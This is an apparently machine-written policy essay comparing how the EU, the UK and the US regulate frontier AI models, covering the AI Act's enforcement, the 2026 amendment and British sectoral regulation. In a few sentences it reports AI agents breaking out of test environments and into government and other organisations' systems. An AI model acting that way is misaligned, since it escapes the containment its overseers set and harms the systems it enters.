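# Top-down and bottom-up regulation of frontier AI: how national regimes differ, whether companies exploit the differences, and how the regimes might converge

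## What is being regulated, and what "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them, and many other organisations use them in products and services. Governments disagree about how to regulate them. The European Union has taken a top-down approach by passing one statute for AI across the whole economy, the AI Act, with a central AI Office to help apply it. The United Kingdom takes a bottom-up approach, leaving AI to the regulators that already oversee medicines, finance, broadcasting and other sectors, each of which applies the powers it has. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws that target the few companies building frontier models.

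Frontier models are built for many purposes, which makes them hard to classify in law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), treats this range of purposes as the difference between frontier AI and conventional tools. Legislators therefore need another way to define which models they cover. EU law uses the category of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, relies partly on a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, who applies a classified test of a model's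 hacking ability. A draft bill in Congress adds a revenue test, under which "large frontier developers" are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Each of these thresholds has weaknesses. A developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but a limit based on that count will not cover a smaller model with dangerous skills. The classified test measures danger directly, but only one kind, and outsiders cannot check the result. A revenue threshold exempts a laboratory with a strong model and few customers.

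### One model, from training to the hospital

Suppose a company in California spends months training a model in its own data centres. The law can apply before anyone outside the company uses the model. It can require the company to have a safety framework, which is a written plan for finding and limiting severe risks, or it can give an authority the power to halt the training run.

Next, the company's own engineers use the model to write code and run experiments, before any customer has it. Product law usually applies only once a product is sold, so it tends not to cover this stage. The Commons committee counts weak controls on training, internal use and containment among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It had in mind recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

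Outside testers may examine a model before its release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, does most of this testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give it early access to their models, and by then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The June executive order adds an optional waiting period, in which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The order also directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get such models for cyber defence.

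Then the company releases the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can change or withdraw the model the next day. But once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download a copy, and the company can't recall those copies even if a regulator orders it to. Duties on open-weight models therefore need to apply before release.

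Say a hospital now buys software that uses the model to summarise patients' notes, and a bank uses the same model to sort loan applications. The company that trained the model is its developer, or "provider" in EU law. The hospital and the bank are deployers. They already answer to regulators of health, finance and data protection, and discrimination law covers them. But these rules apply to how the model is used. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), an account of a parliamentary hearing, reports that Britain's communications regulator, information commissioner and equality commission can act on how an organisation deploys AI but have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product beforehand.

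Finally, a summary leaves out a drug allergy and a patient is hurt. An incident reporting rule would require someone to report this to an authority within a fixed time. If the authority had the power, it could suspend the service while it investigated. The patient may also sue, and a court would then have to decide whether the hospital, the software supplier or the developer pays.

Duties before release and liability after harm are separate tools, and a regime can have one without the other. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee at that hearing, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. The argument for checking first is strongest where the harm could be very large or where nobody can undo the release. But the regulator must know in advance what to test for, which is much harder with a model that has no fixed purpose than with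 a drug. Liability doesn't require this foresight, but it does require a victim who can show what caused the injury and a defendant who can pay. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), doubted that British law ensures this. AI systems are opaque, so a victim may be unable to find out why one produced a given result, and developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm. In the example above, the hospital would pay for a flaw it could not detect or fix.

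### Three choices in one phrase

People who argue about top-down and bottom-up regulation are usually arguing about three questions at once: how many authorities there should be, whether the rules should cover models or uses, and whether the duties should be legally binding. A government can decide each one separately.

The EU is less centralised than the label "top-down" suggests, since the AI Office and the rest of the European Commission share enforcement with bodies in each member state. In the UK, at least 13 regulators have a remit that touches AI, and none has AI as its main task. The regulators at the hearing wanted a body to coordinate them rather than a single super-regulator, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights has since recommended a new AI regulator. In the US, the White House's policy framework of March 2026 opposed creating a federal AI regulator, according to the University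 of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

Whether to regulate the model or its uses is a separate matter. A rule on uses might require a bank to explain why it turned down a loan, while a rule on models might require the developer to find out whether its model can help an attacker break into a power grid, whoever the customers are. Only rules on models can address dangers that arise before a model has any customers. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would write this distinction into American law. States would keep their power over how people use AI but lose, for three years, their power over how companies build it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would count as rules on how companies build AI. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination is a state rule on uses. By June, the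 Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against it, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

A country that has an AI law does not necessarily impose binding duties on companies. Japan has had an AI statute since 2025, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for companies. The government can ask for information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law does and still leave a company free to ignore it.

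The American order also blurs the line between top-down and bottom-up regulation, but it starts from a voluntary scheme. It expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. However, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses how much government involvement comes with the scheme, including the classified tests and a review period that the government manages. Companies may find the scheme hard to refuse, though no statute requires them to join. The public could not judge its terms at first, because officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

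Voluntary access can also stop without anyone breaking a law. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them, lost access to American models when the Trump administration barred testers outside the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Institute had resumed testing by October 2026.

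In early December 2026 the four regimes stand as follows.

| Regime | One authority or many? | Models or uses? | Binding or voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One statute; EU and national bodies share enforcement | Both | Binding, with a voluntary code to help show compliance |
| UK | Many regulators, none dedicated to AI | Mainly uses | Binding for uses under existing law; voluntary for model testing |
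| US federal government | Many agencies, no general AI statute | Uses under existing law; models through testing agreements | Binding for uses; voluntary for models |
| US states | Each state for itself | Both, depending on the state | Binding |

Two of these rows could change soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI that one of its sponsors was still rewriting at the end of November. In Britain, the Commons committee has called for binding rules on frontier developers. The government had not proposed such rules by 1 December, when it asked AI companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

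Rules can also be horizontal, applying across sectors, or vertical, applying to one kind of use. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared the two approaches while the AI Act was still a draft, taking the EU as the mainly horizontal case and China as the mainly vertical one. China had written one regulation for recommendation algorithms and another for synthetic media. Carnegie concluded that neither approach works alone. A purely horizontal law cannot be specific enough for every application, so the EU leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. Many separate vertical laws become expensive to follow, and China made its own more coherent with a common registry of algorithms. China's vertical rules came from the national government, so "vertical" does not mean the same as "bottom-up". Laws on frontier developers fit neither the horizontal nor the vertical label well, because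 they cover a narrow group of companies whose models may be used in any sector.

### Arbitrage and convergence

Where rules differ, a company may be able to use regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where, when or how it does something so that a lighter rule applies, with little change in the activity itself. For example, a Greek shipowner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama. The ship is then subject to that country's rules on crew, tax and inspection while it carries the same cargo between the same ports.

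A company may also find a lighter rule within its own country, by choosing among regulators. Computer Weekly reported that Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's outgoing information commissioner, told parliamentarians that regulators needed to share information and carry out compulsory audits to stop technology companies from "forum shopping" among them. A system of many regulators gives companies more chances to do this than a single authority would, at least where the regulators' remits overlap.

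Convergence is the movement of different regimes towards the same duties, definitions or accepted evidence of compliance. Safety testing of phone chargers is an example. A charger can carry several safety marks because different jurisdictions run their own schemes. But many of those schemes draw on the same international standards, and testing bodies in dozens of countries accept one another's reports, with extra checks for national differences. A manufacturer can therefore test the charger once and use most of the results in many markets. For frontier models, the equivalent would be two governments that keep separate laws but accept the same safety test.

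### Why frontier models strain both approaches

Bottom-up regulation works best when a problem stays inside one field, but software in many fields may rely on the same frontier model. If that model has a flaw, the hospital's software and the bank's may both have it, and so may a school's or a water company's. Each sectoral regulator then deals with the flaw's effects in its own field, and none is responsible for examining the model itself.

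A central authority can take on that job, but it still needs power over the company. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so the Commons committee considers them outside the UK's jurisdiction. They also sell much the same products everywhere. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that a Microsoft executive told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that advanced AI is "transnational by design", and that a Meta executive said his company does not build separate models for different countries. If one country regulates how models are built, such a company must therefore change the model for all its customers, build a separate version for that country, or keep the model out of that country.

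The British government fears the last of these. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against forcing developers to accept independent testing, because the UK might then lose access to frontier models. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes him as saying that it is no use regulating when there is "no one to regulate". His argument depends on a prediction about what companies would do, which can be checked against the EU, where binding duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The argument is much weaker in the United States, where most leading developers are based and Congress could bind them directly.

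## The case for one statute and a central regulator

Supporters of a central AI regulator want to make one authority responsible for examining the model itself, a job no sectoral regulator has. They also want a statute that applies before anyone gets hurt.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who introduced a bill for a British AI Authority in 2023, argues that gaps between regulators already leave people unprotected. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, he complains that Britain leaves AI to regulators with little experience of it, and that some uses have no competent regulator. Opening a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, transcribed by Westminster Brief, he gave the example of young people rejected for jobs by software. They may never learn that software made the decision, and would have little redress if they did. A general statute would cover that software whether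 or not recruitment had its own regulator.

In its overview, *AI Act*, the European Commission defends the EU's law on similar grounds. It accepts that older legislation gives people some protection, but considers this insufficient because people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected applicant who can't learn the reason will struggle to show that the decision was unfair.

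Expertise is another reason to centralise. Few officials can judge whether a frontier model would help someone break into a power grid, and the companies that build such models want to hire the same people. Britain has 13 regulators whose remits touch AI, and they can't all build a team to make such judgements. Events in the EU support this argument. Member states were late setting up the national bodies the AI Act depends on, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave that as one reason for postponing part of the law.

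A central regulator can also help companies, because a developer that sells the same model in 27 countries would rather answer one set of questions than 27. Holmes presents his bill partly as a way to help investors and innovators, who he thinks suffer from the lack of clear and consistent rules.

For frontier models, the point at which duties begin may matter most. In the Lords debate, Baroness Alexander asked ministers to consider regulating AI when companies develop it as well as when people use it. Another peer cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic made that choice itself. A company more interested in profit might have released the model, and a regulator that can act only after an injury could not have stopped it.

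These arguments support different institutions. The job applicant's problem is about how an employer uses AI, while the arguments from expertise and timing are mainly about models. A government could accept the arguments from expertise and timing, set up a central regulator for models, and leave hospitals' use of AI to health regulators. The EU has done something close to this.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

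The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so it covers American developers that sell in Europe. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, contains the wording.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties of every such developer. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, so the supplier of the hospital's note-summarising software should be told the model's limitations. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers who release a model and its weights under a free and open-source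 licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total to train it (Commission guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). This threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so the EU's rule covers smaller models. A developer may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new statute. These powers partly answer the complaint that a count of operations misses small but dangerous models, although the Commission has to notice such a model first.

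Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists two more duties: to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

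A developer must also notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model, according to the Commission's explanation of its powers, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Some duties therefore apply before release, as supporters of central regulation want. But the developer can release the model in the EU without the AI Office's permission, unless the regulator steps in. The Act is less strict in this respect than the law on medicines, with which Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI, because a medicine can't be sold until a regulator approves it.

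### The Code of Practice and who signed it

An instruction to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or when a risk is too high. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign still have the same duties.

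Under Article 53, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard is available. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A standard would give developers more protection than the Code does, because a developer that follows a standard is presumed to comply. Parliament and the Council stated in the 2026 amendment that the Code creates no such presumption, and they removed the Commission's power to approve the Code formally because its legal effect is so limited.

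*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it.

These refusals matter less than they may seem to, because Meta still has the same legal duties as Google. But Meta must persuade the Commission that its own methods of meeting them are good enough. xAI, which accepted only the chapter on severe risks, must do the same for transparency and copyright. A signature also doesn't show how well a company tests its models, so the AI Office has to find that out by examining the company's evidence or testing the models itself.

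### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explained their methods and the AI Office suggested improvements.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can begin by demanding the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must answer, and it risks a fine if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make such a request.

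If the answers leave doubts, the AI Office can evaluate the model for itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose so that it does not have to rely on developers' accounts, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article in the German trade magazine etailment.

The European Commission's strongest measures are in Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The Commission may require a developer to comply with its duties and, if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It may also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

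The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, and a company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million. Soares reports that the Commission had just fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, so the largest companies are familiar with penalties of this size.

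The Commission describes dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. Some campaigners worry that it will rely on dialogue for too long. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's president before August, asking her to use the powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

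### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used its power to demand information within the first month. On 1 September it confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026), but it did not say when. Of two later accounts, Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in their dealings under the Act, so he was well placed to know when the letters came. The later date was a Saturday, on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

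The Commission sent one of two sets of questions to selected developers of the most advanced models, weeks after models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Nemko Digital, drawing on an interview with Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked how these developers would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said she had not sent the questions to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October she named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients of requests.

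The other set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, they had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a reader who knows the rest of the Act. A company may decline to answer a "simple" request when the AI Office is investigating a finished AI product, but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model must answer.

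A request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the law, but the episode supports part of the case for a central regulator. One office asked American and Chinese companies the same kinds of question within weeks of gaining the power to ask, and no member state had to run its own inquiry. The episode also shows the drawback of a year without enforcement, since more than 30 companies had apparently neither published the required summaries nor come forward to discuss them.

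### The 2026 amendment

The EU had amended the Act before the AI Office sent those letters. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI and gave the AI Office more duties.

High-risk uses are those that can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists some of them in an annex, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The rules for these were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The others involve AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. The high-risk rules for these products have been postponed to 2 August 2028.

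Parliament and the Council explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models didn't change. The developer of the model behind the bank's loan software therefore already has duties under the Act, but the high-risk duties for the software don't apply for another year. Until then, the loan applicant depends mostly on the older laws that the Commission considers insufficient.

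The amendment also extended the AI Office's authority from models to some of the products that companies build with them. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for an AI system if the company that made it, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, as with a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. The Office also supervises AI systems in the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act.

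For these systems the AI Office has powers much like those of a competition authority. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but must first get a court's permission if national law requires it. The Office can make a company's promises legally binding. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Developers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems of this kind to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

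The inspection power covers only premises in the EU, which limits its use for frontier AI. An American developer's main laboratory and data centres may all be in the United States. The Office can still demand information and access from such a company, and it can threaten the company's European sales.

### What national authorities and product law keep

Even after the amendment, the AI Office supervises only part of what the AI Act covers. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems and for most organisations that use them. The Office also lacks exclusive authority over some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police forces, border authorities, banks and courts.

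| What needs supervision | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that trained the model | The AI Office, outside the excepted fields |
| AI built into a very large online platform | The AI Office |
| Recruitment software that a separate company built on the model | A national authority |
| Hospital software that counts as a medical device | A national authority, alongside medical device law |
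| A safety component in industrial machinery | Mainly the authorities that apply machinery law |
| AI that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

The EU has moved some way towards the bottom-up approach for machinery. The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk rules because manufacturers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping laws. The Commission must now write comparable AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. For certain other products, the Commission may lift individual duties in the Act if the product's own law already gives people the same protection.

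This division brings back some of the boundaries that a single statute was supposed to remove. Suppose the hospital's software leaves out the drug allergy because of a flaw in the underlying model. A national authority is responsible for the software, but only the AI Office can demand that the model's developer fix the flaw, so the two have to work together. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information from a model's developer. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Office directly.

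If a national authority suspects a breach in a product that only the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. That is a long time if the product is hurting people, although the Office may act sooner. The advantage over the British system is that the law names an authority for the model and gives it the power to act.

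### British and American proposals

Lord Holmes's bill would create a milder body than the AI Office, and his summary of the bill mentions no power to test or withdraw a model. The proposed AI Authority would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. The bill would also write principles such as safety, fairness and contestability into law, and strengthen duties on labelling, auditing and the use of copyrighted works. In the Lords debate, he also said that businesses should have AI responsible officers.

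The Authority would therefore help the rejected job applicant more than it would help with a dangerous frontier model. It would sit above the sectoral regulators without replacing them, much as those regulators had asked. Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator, but this figure doesn't show whether people would prefer one regulator or several.

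Another peer wanted to strengthen the government's existing expertise. He had proposed a bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, because a future government could otherwise close it overnight. The institute would advise on whether a model was safe, and ministers could make rules based on its advice.

American proposals go further, though none is law and the White House opposed a federal AI regulator in March. On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. Companies could face fines of up to $250,000 per violation for each day they failed to comply, or about $91 million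 for one violation that lasted a year. The EU's cap of 3% of turnover is higher than that for any company with turnover above about $3 billion, though a company with several violations could owe more under the American bill. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

A separate group of senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, recounts a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew of the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. They could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court.

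The senators had published no text by 14 September and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. If they kept the proposed power to block a release, American law would in that respect be closer to the regulation of medicines than the AI Act is. American developers could avoid the EU's rules by leaving the EU market, but they could not avoid an American law that way.

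### Rigidity, late standards and over-regulation

Legislators can reduce the risk that a general statute is out of date by the time it applies if they define AI by what it does, as the EU's AI Act does. They then don't need a new definition for each new design. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, fit every part of the Act's definition. They note that the AI Office had issued no specific guidance on agents by early 2026, but they regard the Act's lack of a legal category for agents as deliberate.

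The law's broad wording covers agents but leaves companies unsure how to comply. Nannini and colleagues conclude that some high-risk agents currently can't comply at all, because their behaviour changes after release in ways nobody can trace. If such an agent ranks job applicants, keeping it off the market may be the right result. That would be harder to defend if the agent worked better than the people it replaced and lacked only the required paperwork.

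Legislators can also amend a statute, as the EU has just done. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later. Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but developers can release several models in that time. The power to change the 10²⁵ threshold or designate a single model is more useful for frontier AI because officials can use it without waiting for a new law.

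Late standards are a more serious problem. The AI Act states what a high-risk system must achieve, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have to turn these requirements into technical instructions. In January 2026 only one of the seven main standards, on quality management, had been through public consultation. The other six, on subjects such as cybersecurity and bias, were still working drafts. The standards bodies shortened their procedures and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

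The EU responded by postponing the high-risk rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission first proposed to tie the new dates to when the standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies can plan, but they could face the same difficulty again if the standards are delayed further. The general-purpose rules avoided this delay because the Code of Practice was ready and developers could use it in place of a standard. The trouble with standards is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that one statute can manage thousands of different uses than to doubt central regulation of a few developers.

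In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to the amount of regulation as well as its timing. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic, so that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". In the Lords debate, one peer argued that heavy rules may protect large companies from smaller rivals, because large companies can afford compliance departments. He also thought that companies had commercial reasons to be careful, since Anthropic had given Mythos to the AI Security Institute for testing though no law required it.

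The Commission answers that the Act sorts uses by risk and that most AI systems pose little or none. The amendment also reduced some burdens, for example by allowing smaller companies a simpler quality management system and softening a duty to train staff in AI. Holmes answers the British critics with the history of telecoms, where he thinks regulation helped the industry grow. His comparison shows that an industry can grow under regulation, but not that these particular rules are worth their cost.

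Raposo's criticism concerns the high-risk rules. It is weaker against the duties for models with systemic risk, because few small companies can afford to train a model on that scale. The Article 53 duties apply to more companies, as the copyright letters to more than 30 of them show. Anthropic's voluntary caution doesn't show that other developers would be as cautious, and the purpose of a rule is to restrain a developer that would have released the model.

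Supporters of the Act worry instead that the AI Office may be too weak to enforce it. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. To address the shortage, Touzet proposes concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models.

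Hiring would not remove the political pressure. After the Commission announced the fine on Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so the institution that decides whether to fine an American developer must also deal with any American retaliation. If the Commission held back for that reason, no national authority could enforce the rules on general-purpose models in its place.

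## The case for existing regulators and voluntary testing

Unlike the EU, a country that leaves AI to many regulators does not depend on one office's willingness to act. It can also start regulating immediately, because the regulators and most of the law they apply already exist. But the main argument for the bottom-up approach is about where harm comes from.

A model that drops a sentence when it summarises a novel does little damage, but the same error with a patient's notes could kill the patient. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, offered the Joint Committee on Human Rights two analogies in February 2026. AI may be like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly leave to each sector to control where its effects are most acute, or it may be more like medicines and need more specific regulation. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality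 and Human Rights Commission, told the committee that AI "is not one thing", since the term covers live facial recognition as well as general-purpose chatbots.

If the harm from an AI system depends on how it is used, the regulator has to understand that use. A health regulator knows which omissions from a patient's notes are dangerous, and a financial regulator knows which reasons for refusing a loan are acceptable. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Brabners, warns that a central body could lack this knowledge and apply the same rules to fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

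Existing law also binds companies that use AI. At a later hearing, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan argued that a company has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an old statistical method such as linear regression (transcript in Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the Equality Act, whether a manager or software made the decision.

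Existing regulators can also respond faster, up to a point. A regulator can revise its guidance without asking Parliament, while even a quick amendment to the EU's AI Act took eight months. But guidance can only explain powers that the regulator already has. When British ministers found that the Online Safety Act didn't cover some AI chatbots, they had to ask Parliament for new powers. Stephenson gave a worse example. Live facial recognition came into use in 2016, and ten years later the government was only beginning to look at how to regulate it.

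Three British bodies have accepted the argument, provided that the government gives existing regulators the guidance, powers or money they need. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, decided that the UK did not need a new regulator but doubted that existing ones could cope without guidance from a central body, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*. In 2024 the Commons science committee said the sectoral approach was right but told the next government to be ready to legislate if any regulator lacked the powers it needed, Wired-Gov reported. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends more money for existing regulators and new laws only for known gaps.

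### How the British design works

The UK's Conservative government set out its approach in a White Paper in March 2023. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* lists the five principles it gave regulators. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be open enough for people to understand how they reach decisions, and they should treat people fairly. Someone should be accountable for them, and people should be able to challenge a decision that affects them and have it corrected.

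The principles are not law. Each regulator interprets them for its own field and applies them with its existing powers. For the Information Commissioner, fairness is mainly about how organisations use personal data, while for the Equality and Human Rights Commission it is about discrimination. The White Paper raised the possibility of a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but left it for later.

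Regulators working separately may miss a risk that none of them covers, so the White Paper also promised a central function inside government to monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps and overlaps, and help regulators act consistently. The government was slow to set this up, and a House of Lords (2024) committee report on large language models titled one section "Where are the central functions?"

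In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Each was to describe the risks in its field, its ability to deal with them, and what it would do over the following year. Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the medicines regulator were among those that did. The plans showed companies and the public what each regulator intended, but were less useful for finding gaps because each regulator wrote about its own field.

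Four regulators also meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. They share expertise and have run a joint advice service for companies whose products are regulated by more than one of them. Breeze told the Joint Committee that four members was "about right", partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. The medical devices regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission are not members, though the Commission joined the members for a project on fairness in AI.

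The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements. Breeze said that Ofcom finds this very helpful because its own powers do not extend to the development of models. The testing gives regulators knowledge they could not get themselves. However, the institute can't order a developer to fix a serious flaw, and most of the regulators that can give orders can give them only to the companies using the model.

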